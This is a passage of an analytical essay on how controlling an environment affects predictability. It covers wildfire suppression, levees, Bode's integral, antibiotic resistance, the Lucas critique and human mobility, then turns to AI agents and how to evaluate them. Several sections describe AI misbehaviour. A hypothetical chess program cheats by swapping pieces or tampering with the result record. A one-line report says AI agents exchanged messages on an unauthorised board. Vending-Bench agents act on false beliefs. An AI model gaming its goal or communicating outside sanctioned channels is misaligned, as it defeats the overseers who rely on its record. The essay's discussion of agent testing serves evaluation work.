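Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity rose by as much as 102 years of climate change would have raised it without suppression.

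Maximum suppression still reduces the total area burned, and although that area doubles quickly, it starts from a much lower level. In the simulation, suppression can shrink a fire but can't intensify it, so average severity rises only because suppression prevents most of the mild burning. The simulation leaves out the fuel that one year's suppression adds to the next year's, which would make the worst fires worse, so Kreider and colleagues think they may have underestimated the total effect. The simulation also assumes uniform fuel and no shortage of crews, although the pattern resembles US records, in which 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area.

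Suppression means people encounter fewer fires, but most of those they encounter are bad. It also makes a year's damage harder to forecast, relative to its size. If 1,000 fires start and ten of them do 91% of the burning, the total depends mostly on those ten unusual fires. Without suppression, the damage would be spread over hundreds of fires, so errors in forecasting individual fires would partly cancel out. The firefighters' own behaviour is still easy to predict, because they attack every fire.

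Suppression doesn't always concentrate burning in this way. In a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. It also reduced large fires' share of the burned area, which was 82–85% without suppression. The outcome probably depends on which fires crews can stop and how many.

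### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river's small and medium floods off the land behind it, which makes that land more attractive to build on. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combines about 70 years of land-use data with records of thousands of levee systems. It finds that urban growth accelerated more on the protected land than around it, especially in the central and western states.

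This building increases what a flood can destroy if it overtops or breaks the levee. Knox et al. (2022) repeat a 1995 estimate that US flood losses were 2.5 times higher in the second half of the twentieth century, after the country had spent billions of dollars on protection. But the country also became richer and more populous, so the estimate doesn't show that levees increased losses overall.

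Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years on average, and a levee reduces this to once a century. The average loss falls from ten houses a year to one. If builders then add 50 houses, the average rises to 1.5, still far below ten, but the flood that does come reaches 150 houses instead of 100. There would have to be 1,000 houses behind the levee before the average loss was as high as it was originally. (This ignores the extra depth and speed of the water when a levee breaks, which would make the comparison less favourable.)

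The levee, like the flatmates' agreement about the salt, makes the world more predictable on average but makes a lapse more surprising. If residents know the true chance of a flood, their average surprisal falls from 0.33 a year to 0.06, while the surprisal of a flood rises from 2.3 to 4.6. If they wrongly think the chance is one in 10,000, the surprisal of a flood is 9.2, but the yearly average is still only 0.09. People can therefore be badly wrong about the danger and still be less surprised, on average, than they were before the levee. Average surprisal supports the control view here, but it's a poor measure of whether residents are prepared for a flood.

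### When success hides the danger

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argues that when managers reduce the natural range of variation in an ecosystem, it becomes less resilient, or less able to absorb an outside shock. Control that works for years then ends in crises and surprises.

Fire suppression also shows how tolerance can decay. Kreider and colleagues point out that fires let a plant community reorganise as conditions change. Where fires are rare, the forest keeps species that suited an earlier climate. This mismatch may go unnoticed until a severe fire kills the old trees and the same species fail to grow back.

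Holling and Meffe worry about the managers as much as about the ecosystem. An agency that succeeds at first may cut its research and monitoring and focus on making control cheaper. Businesses and towns invest as though the control will last. When trouble comes, they demand more of the same control, which treats the symptom while the cause gets worse. Cutting the monitoring is especially risky because, as Zaichyk showed for learning systems, a good performance record may not reveal that conditions are drifting.

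*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) breaks this theory into separate causal steps and combines it with related work by James Scott and James Acheson. In one sequence, managers simplify a system to maximise one output, suppress whatever their simplified model leaves out, and eventually damage functions that output depends on. In another, the first solution creates institutions and investments that make it hard to abandon. Cox complains that earlier writers stated the theory too loosely to be tested reliably, and accepts that some of this control is unavoidable or even desirable.

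Holling and Meffe write that command and control "usually" has unforeseen consequences, but they support this with examples they selected, which can't show how often it happens. A sample that included more successes might look quite different. Their argument is still some reason to think that a manager's behaviour can remain predictable while the managed environment becomes less so. Someone who knows that an agency is locked into its approach can forecast how it will respond to a crisis they couldn't have foreseen.

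### Bode's integral

Control theory has an exact result in which less disturbance in one place means more in another. Engineers break a disturbance down by frequency, from slow drifts to rapid jitter, and ask what feedback does to each part. The sensitivity $|S(j\omega)|$ is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. A value of 0.1 means a tenfold reduction, and a value above 1 means that feedback makes the disturbance worse. Hendrik Bode showed that, for many systems,

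$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it harms, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

A shower with a long pipe roughly illustrates the reason. If the water slowly gets colder, the person using it can correct the change by turning the tap. If the water swings between hot and cold every few seconds, her correction for a cold spell may arrive just as the water turns hot again, and scald her. A more responsive user would correct the slow drift better but make the fast swings worse.

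Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold over a frequency band of width 1. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.30, so the controller must add 2.30 of positive area elsewhere. If it spreads this area evenly over a band of width 2, the logarithm there is 1.15 and disturbances grow by a factor of about 3.2. Over a band of width 10 the factor is 1.26, and over a width of 1,000 it is 1.002.

Stein (2003) explains that a controller can rarely make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it over a huge range of frequencies. It would have to respond very precisely at every frequency in that range, and real hardware becomes unreliable above some limit. The controller therefore has to fit nearly all the amplification below that limit. Stein compares a control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of it.

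Even when the areas balance, the net harm depends on which disturbances occur. We can measure disturbances by their power, which is the square of their size. For the controller that spreads its amplification over a width of 2, if 99% of the power lies in the band it controls and the rest in the band it makes worse, total power falls by 89%. If the power is split evenly between the two bands, total power rises fivefold.

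### The assumptions behind the zero

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) states the conditions for the integral to hold. The loop must be linear, so that doubling the disturbance doubles the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. It must be stable both with and without feedback, and its response must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

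If a loop's response falls off only as the inverse of the frequency, the sensitivity integral is negative and improvement can exceed deterioration. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the example of a loop with the response $(s+1)/s^2$, for which the integral is $-\pi/2$. Feedback in this loop reduces disturbances below a frequency of 1 by more, in total, than it amplifies those above.

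If the system is unstable without control, the integral is positive, and the controller must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. Stein's example is balancing a stick on one's hand. A stick of length $L$ falls away at a rate of $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, so a short stick falls faster. He estimates that a person can respond to frequencies up to roughly 10 to 15 radians per second. If the limit is 12, someone who spreads the amplification evenly over that range amplifies disturbances about 2.3 times with a one-metre stick and about 13 times with a ten-centimetre one, which is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

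### How far this applies to agents that learn

Bode's integral applies to agents that learn only as an analogy, because it assumes that a system's response stays the same, and a learner's response changes with experience. The integral also assumes linearity, but in forests and towns a fire twice as intense can do far more than twice the damage. The causes differ too. Feedback amplifies fast disturbances because it responds too late, whereas a forest where fires have been suppressed burns badly because it contains more fuel. No law fixes the total amount of fire damage in a forest, so managers might reduce small and large fires together, or increase both.

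An agent can also change its surroundings so that they need less correction. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) studies chemical systems with a buffer, which takes up a substance when there is too much and releases it when there is too little. Faster uptake by the buffer lowers the value of Bode's integral, so feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them less at others. Thick walls similarly steady a house's temperature by absorbing heat during the day and releasing it at night. Much environment-shaping is closer to building thick walls than to adjusting a thermostat, so the waterbed effect may not describe it well.

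A different limit does apply to controllers that learn. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) derive lower bounds on error for any controller that keeps the system stable without seeing the future. The bounds depend on the part of the disturbance that can't be predicted from its past. Suppose independent, normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 1 are added to the controller's commands in a linear system. The typical size of the combined signal can't fall below 1. If one component of the system grows by half at each step when left alone, the minimum is 1.5.

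This result implies a limit on how predictable an agent can make its world by reacting to events. But it doesn't show that controlling one disturbance must make another worse. Evidence for that has to come from details of the particular environment, such as the amount of fuel in a forest or the number of houses behind a levee.

### When the environment adapts

Some environments contain things that change in response to control. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria, which leaves more room for resistant ones. Soon after penicillin came into general use, the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested staphylococci from infected patients at a London hospital. About 14% were resistant in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. As the resistant strains spread, doctors who prescribed the drug as before got worse results.

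A calculation shows why such failures can seem sudden. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and each round of treatment kills 90% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. Both kinds then regrow at the same rate, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria rises tenfold each round. The treatment kills about 90% of all the bacteria in each of the first four rounds and 89% in the fifth, then 82%, 45% and 8% in the next three. Someone with only the first five results would have almost no warning of the decline.

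A stronger drug can fail sooner. If it kills 99% of the susceptible bacteria, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria rises a hundredfold each round, and by the fourth round the drug kills only about half of the total. More effective control can therefore make the surprise come sooner, unless it eliminates the infection first. An infection of 100,000 bacteria would probably start with no resistant ones, so a strong enough drug could eliminate it. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once partly because few bacteria are resistant to all of them.

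Resistance makes the world less predictable to a doctor who relies on the old success rate, and makes her behaviour less stable because she has to change drugs. The condition under which repeated refitting settles doesn't cover this case, because the same drug was used against different bacteria in Barber's hospital in 1948 than in 1946. Bacteria adapt without a plan, whereas the designers of hostile scaffolds study their users to exploit them.

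People can also adapt to control by anticipating it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship in past economic data may fail once a government bases a policy on it. The data record decisions people made when they expected the old policy, and people will decide differently when they expect the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

In a simplified version of a standard example, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. Inflation has varied around 2%, which everyone expects, so unemployment has been 4% in years when inflation reached 4%. A government sees this pattern in the records, takes it for a stable trade-off, and raises inflation to 4% permanently. In the first year unemployment falls to 4%, as predicted. Then people come to expect 4% inflation and set wages accordingly,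 so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%. If people always expect last year's inflation, the government can hold unemployment at 4% only by raising inflation to 6%, then 8%, and so on.

The people in this example follow the same rule throughout, agreeing wages that allow for the inflation they expect. Their behaviour changes because the policy changed what they expect. An economist who knows the rule can forecast this, but fitting the old data alone isn't enough. Lucas's argument shows only that relationships in the old data can break. If hardly anyone notices a policy, they may hold for years.

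### Keeping some disturbance on purpose

An agent that foresees these problems can control its surroundings less tightly. Kreider and colleagues simulated several policies, including progressive suppression, which lets mild fires spread and puts more effort into intense ones. Compared with no suppression, it reduced the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity by about 15–17% on average. As the climate dried, burned area took 44 years to double under progressive suppression, compared with 14 under maximum suppression. They admit that this policy may be impractical or unsafe in places, especially near homes, and would probably produce more light smoke.

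Foresters can also light fires themselves in suitable weather. These prescribed burns use up fuel and leave a patchier landscape, but they can escape. In 2022, burns set by the US Forest Service started the Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon fires, which merged into the largest wildfire on record in New Mexico. The agency said that year that 99.84% of its prescribed fires go as planned. Deliberate disturbance can therefore lead to many calm outcomes and a rare disaster, as can the policy it's meant to replace.

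Holling and Meffe recommend that managers keep the critical kinds and ranges of natural variation. For rivers, UC Davis describes proposals to move some levees back from the water, add bypass channels and arrange for some land to flood. Growers of crops that produce their own insecticide do something similar. They plant a refuge of ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects survive and breed with any resistant ones, and accept some damage each year so that the insecticide keeps working.

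For a learner, the equivalent of a prescribed burn is exploration, or trying things whose results it can't yet predict. *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) similarly recommended that managers treat their policies as experiments. Exploring could help the very orderly agent in the earlier calculation, which learned so slowly that a fifth of its situations stayed unfamiliar. If exploring raises $s$ from 2.5% a month to 3.5% but doubles the learning rate $r$ from 10% to 20%, the unfamiliar share falls to about 15%. A prescribed burn removes fuel whether or not anyone learns from it, but exploration helps only if the agent learns something that applies to the dangerous cases, and practice with small disturbances may teach it little about large ones.

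It's sometimes better to accept a few larger surprises than to keep the small ones. If a levee makes floods rarer but more severe, and the town behind it loses far fewer houses on average, residents might reasonably prefer the levee even if they understand the risk. The choice is harder if the rare event would destroy the agent or leave it unable to recover, because later calm years can't make up for the loss.

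Smallpox is a disturbance that hardly anyone would want back. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination could eradicate it because it had no animal host. After the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980, countries that were still vaccinating the public stopped. Most people born since then have no immunity, so if the virus accidentally escaped from a laboratory, it could spread through a population far less protected than the one that last faced it. Governments keep stocks of vaccine in case this happens.

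## Whether outside observers can predict an agent that reshapes its surroundings

Stable surroundings can let problems build up, but these may take decades to appear. Until then, other people should find it easy to predict an agent that has settled into such surroundings. Records of people's daily movements partly support this.

### Where people will be in the next hour

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) estimated how well the best possible method could forecast a person's location from one hour to the next. They used three months of billing records from a mobile phone company, which show the nearest mast each time someone used a phone. They chose 50,000 people who used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Even so, a typical person's location was unknown in about 70% of hours. They dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps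 and, for the rest, extrapolated to estimate the result that complete records would have given.

They then calculated each person's entropy, which is the average surprisal of the next location for a forecaster who makes full use of the record. Someone who moved at random among the places they visited would typically have an entropy of about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The real figure was usually about 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places. A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy $S$ into a ceiling $\Pi$ on the share of correct forecasts:

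$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of places and $H(\Pi)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the forecast is right. With 64 places and a ceiling of 93%, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42 bits, for a total of roughly 0.8. Most people's ceilings were close to 93%, and nobody's was below 80%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

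The title of Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), overstates the study's finding. The study was about location, to within the few square kilometres around a phone mast, and 93% was a limit that no method had reached. A simple rule, guessing the place where the person was most often found at that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) mentions a later estimate that put the limit at 88%.

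A more serious criticism is that people mostly stay where they are. Suppose a woman goes to work in the morning and comes home in the evening. A forecaster who always says she will be where she was an hour ago is right in 22 hours out of 24, or 92% of the time, but misses both journeys. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, instead used GPS data from 604 people to measure how predictable each person's next place was, and found a predictability of only about 71%.

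People are hard to predict partly because they keep trying new places. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) reports that, in data from more than 400 people, 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not been before, and people visited about 70% of places only once. A forecaster who chooses only among a person's known places can therefore get at most 75–80% of the moves in this data right.

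Settled people are quite easy to forecast, though less so than the headline suggests. It is less clear how much of their predictability comes from environment-shaping. People choose their homes and often their jobs, but we can't tell from phone records whether someone arranged a convenient life or put up with an inconvenient one. The forecaster also needs months of each person's history, which may lose much of its value if the person moves, since the students who changed university kept their old habits only where the setting stayed similar.

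### Knowing the result without the moves

An observer may be able to predict what an agent will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player trying to predict Kasparov's next move can only guess the move that looks best to her. She would guess the same move for any other grandmaster in that position, so believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help her predict his moves, but it does lead her to expect him to win.

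Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Suppose the route has 20 junctions, and at each one the passenger thinks left, right and straight on are equally likely. There are then about 3.5 billion possible routes, so whichever one the friend takes has a surprisal of about 22. If the passenger is 99% sure of reaching the airport, arriving has a surprisal of 0.01. To be that sure, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know any of the streets himself.

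Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its exact moves, and anyone able to foresee them could have played at least as well as Deep Blue. But the programmers knew it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* replies that none of this requires intelligence. A thermostat set to 20 °C lets us predict the temperature of a room, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. If the weather would leave the room $d$ degrees too cold, a perfect thermostat adds exactly $d$ degrees of heating. This keeps the temperature constant by making the heating vary exactly as much as the weather does, so the uncertainty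 moves from the result to the actions. Someone with a good weather forecast could predict both, so predictability still depends on what the observer knows.

An outcome can be predictable without any intelligence behind it. A pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can calculate its path. But if someone blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, whereas a friend driving somewhere will take another road if one is closed. A forecast based on an agent's goal can therefore survive changes in the surroundings, as long as the forecaster has identified the goal correctly and the agent is capable enough.

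### When the player can change the board

Yudkowsky says he knows Kasparov's motives "within the confines of the chess board". The rules of chess fix what counts as winning and which moves are possible. An agent that shapes its environment may not be confined in this way. *Real is rich*, an article about the many things in the real world that affect one another, lists other ways to win a real game of chess, such as swapping pieces while the opponent isn't looking, bribing the referee or drugging the opponent.

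In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice playing a strong chess program. She can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and disturb the pieces, so her uncertainty is large but harmless. If the program could do such things, she might be even surer of losing and have much less idea of what would happen to her in the meantime.

Suppose a player that wins 80% of its games by ordinary play starts secretly swapping pieces, which wins it half of the games it would otherwise have failed to win. Its win rate rises to 90%, and for an observer who knows this, the surprisal of a win falls from 0.22 to 0.11 nats. But she must now allow for illegal moves when she predicts the play, and she can infer less from the result about how the game went.

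The side effects depend on the route an agent takes to its goal. A passenger in an ordinary car hardly cares which streets his friend chooses, because one is much like another. If the friend drives a bulldozer and is willing to go through houses, a traffic jam can no longer make them late, so their arrival is more certain. But the passenger and the people who live along the route now have good reason to care which way the friend goes, because it determines which houses are destroyed.

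Even the outcome becomes easier to forecast only under some conditions. Kasparov's chess record is poor evidence of how well he would bribe a referee. If his opponent can change the board too, the result may become less certain. The Arbital article on uncontainability points out that a system can be unpredictable without being more capable than a person, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. An observer may then be unable to predict either its moves or the result.

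The agent's goal may also be unclear. A player that wants to win at chess and a player that wants the official record to show a win behave identically as long as honest play is the only way to affect the record. Watching thousands of honest games would therefore give an observer no evidence about which player she was watching. The two players would behave differently once the second could alter the record directly.

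METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of AI agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

### Good forecasts from a wrong model

An observer with many observations can forecast an agent's behaviour well and still misunderstand the agent. People can even misunderstand themselves this way. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who gives too little weight to the future and overestimates how much he gives it. He remembers what he did but not exactly why, and he never revises this flattering belief. When he does something he didn't expect, he explains it by changing his beliefs about something else.

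One of their examples is a student who goes to too many parties. Suppose parties are worth 10 to him on average, and each has a later cost $\kappa$ of 4. He gives the future a weight $\beta$ of 0.7 but thinks he gives it a weight $\tilde\beta$ of 0.9. When he decides, he relies half on his general belief about parties, $\tilde\theta$, and half on how appealing this month's parties seem, which averages the true value of 10. In a simple version of the model, the number he attends each month and the number he predicts are, on average,

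$$\text{attends} = \tfrac12\tilde\theta + \tfrac12(10) - \beta\kappa, \qquad \text{predicts} = \tilde\theta - \tilde\beta\kappa$$

If his belief about parties starts out correct, he expects to attend 6.4 and actually attends 7.2. He concludes that parties must be more fun than he thought. This makes him go to more of them, and he keeps revising his belief until it reaches 11.6, where his predictions are right. Then the cost of each party doubles to 8, perhaps because he starts a job with early mornings:

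| | Predicts | Attends |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| After long experience | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Just after the cost doubles | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| After long experience of the new cost | 6.0 | 6.0 |

His forecast is perfect in the second row, even though he is wrong about parties and about himself, because the two errors cancel at the old cost. When the cost changes, they stop cancelling because he expects to respond to the change more strongly than he does. He then raises his opinion of parties again to explain why he is still going, and part of the improvement disappears. If he had understood his own impatience, he would have attended 7.2 parties at the old cost, so the mistake also changed what he did.

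Heidhues and colleagues prove that an outside observer can make the same mistake. She has unlimited data on what people do, what they expect to do and how much they would pay to cut back, and she assumes that they know how much they enjoy parties. With inexperienced people, she estimates both weights correctly. Experienced people predict their own behavior perfectly, so she concludes that they understand themselves and estimates their real weight on the future at 0.9. She has no reason to reject this model because it fits all the data. But she would expect the higher cost to cut attendance by 3.6 at first, when the actual cut is 2.8.

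The best real evidence they offer comes from a study by Allcott and colleagues of people who take out payday loans, small, expensive loans meant to last until the next wage. Inexperienced borrowers had a measured weight on the future of 0.73 but believed it was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. If experience had only taught people about their own impatience, the believed weight should have fallen to 0.73. Instead, it was 0.06 lower among experienced borrowers, while the measured weight was 0.13 higher. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how much a payment for borrowing less would change their behaviour, as the model predicts.

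This evidence is suggestive, but it compares two groups of borrowers who may have differed from the start. Allcott and colleagues offer another explanation, that borrowers understood their impatience all along and learned how unpleasant repayment was. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for the kind of false self-knowledge they describe.

The general point holds without the payday loans. Many combinations of enjoyment and impatience would produce the same attendance at one cost. Observing the student for more months at that cost would measure his attendance more precisely, but it wouldn't show which combination is right. Observing him at a second cost, before he has had time to change his beliefs, would help to distinguish between them.

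Lucas made a related point about governments that trust patterns in old economic data. In his case a change of policy breaks the pattern, but an agent that shapes its environment can itself cause the change that makes a forecast of its behavior fail. For example, the student might choose to take the job with early mornings. He would then expect the job to change his habits more than it will, and anyone who had learned to forecast his behavior from his own confident predictions would also be wrong.

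### Testing an agent that will build somewhere else

People who test an agent before relying on it usually choose the surroundings. If the agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in those surroundings. Applying that figure to later use assumes that later situations come from the same source as the tests, and an agent that makes lasting changes to its surroundings may undermine that assumption by doing its job.

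Ordinary changes in an agent's surroundings are easier to prepare for than changes the agent makes itself. A tester who knows that a delivery robot will work in the snow can test it in the snow. It is harder to test an agent in a place it hasn't built yet, especially if what it builds depends on how it behaves over several months. Resetting the surroundings after each test keeps results comparable, but it also removes the changes the tester needs to see.

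Testers can let an agent run for longer and keep its changes from one session to the next. They can also vary its incentives, since a change in incentives exposed the student. Neither method covers every environment the agent might create, but both reveal more than repeating the same test. The tests can be simple. A conversation is the easiest environment for a language model to shape, and researchers can run one for a few dozen turns at little expense.

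### Two copies in conversation

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, each copy's input comes almost entirely from the other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies that were told little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, with spiritual language, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts Anthropic analysed, about 96 times in each on average.

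Anthropic called this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the conversations recalls being startled that every one followed nearly the same pattern. Anthropic had not predicted the pattern before seeing it, but anyone who had read those transcripts could then predict the next conversation fairly well.

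Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to repeatedly feeding an AI-made picture back into an image generator. A bias too slight to notice in one picture can build up over many rounds. If each turn made a theme 5% more prominent, for instance, it would be about 4.3 times as prominent after 30 turns. Models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes could work similarly. This account is plausible and would explain why tests of single answers gave little warning, but the analogy doesn't establish it.

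The result also depended on the surroundings. When the copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual phase. When an automated tester gave the model a definite task or role, it still reached that phase within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. A forecaster who knew only about the open-ended conversations would have expected the phase far more often.

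Nor did the forecast carry over to later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) repeats the experiment, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The spiritual ending appears in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. Other endings took its place:

| Model | Commonest ending reported | Share of conversations |
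|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The main topic also changed between models. It was consciousness in 72% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. (These figures count only the main topic, so they aren't comparable with the 90–100% for Opus 4.) An observer could learn each model's habits by watching it, but they were a poor guide to the next generation's.

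When Anthropic sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over, the content of the conversations was new each time, but their overall course was fairly regular. The content included a play with two cows and a crow, and a tower that gained a floor with every greeting. After about seven puzzled turns, the model chose some way to fill the conversation, elaborated on it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number, and ended with very short replies. An observer could predict this course without knowing what the story would be. The pattern can be explained without a goal like Kasparov's, so a predictable ending is weak evidence that a system is trying to reach it.

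### A simulated year in business

Conversations between copies have no task and hardly any consequences. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test an agent on a long task, running a simulated vending-machine business. The Decoder reported that in the original version, every model had some runs that went wrong. An agent might believe that an order had arrived when it hadn't, then get stuck in a loop or give up. In some runs, agents entered what Andon Labs called "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. These failures occurred whatever the size of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so limited context is unlikely to be the main cause.

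Those results come from older models, but they show why a forecast of average performance can be of little use for a single run. An observer could be confident that some runs would fail without knowing which. The failures began with a mistaken belief about the business, which shaped everything the agent did next.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, in which an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a full simulated year. Some suppliers are adversarial, and the agent has to process many millions of tokens (small pieces of text). The main score is the average of five runs. Five runs that each end with $5,000 have the same average as four that end with $6,250 and one that ends with nothing, but someone about to hand over a business would see them quite differently. The score also leaves out how the agent made the money, so a manager who expects a good profit may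 not expect how the agent treats suppliers and customers.

Andon Labs has since moved some of this work out of the simulation. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes agents running real cafés, shops and radio stations, and a way to turn the businesses' records into tests that others can repeat. Such a test could show how a new agent handles the suppliers, staff and customers that an earlier agent left behind, but it would show less about the business the new agent would have built instead.
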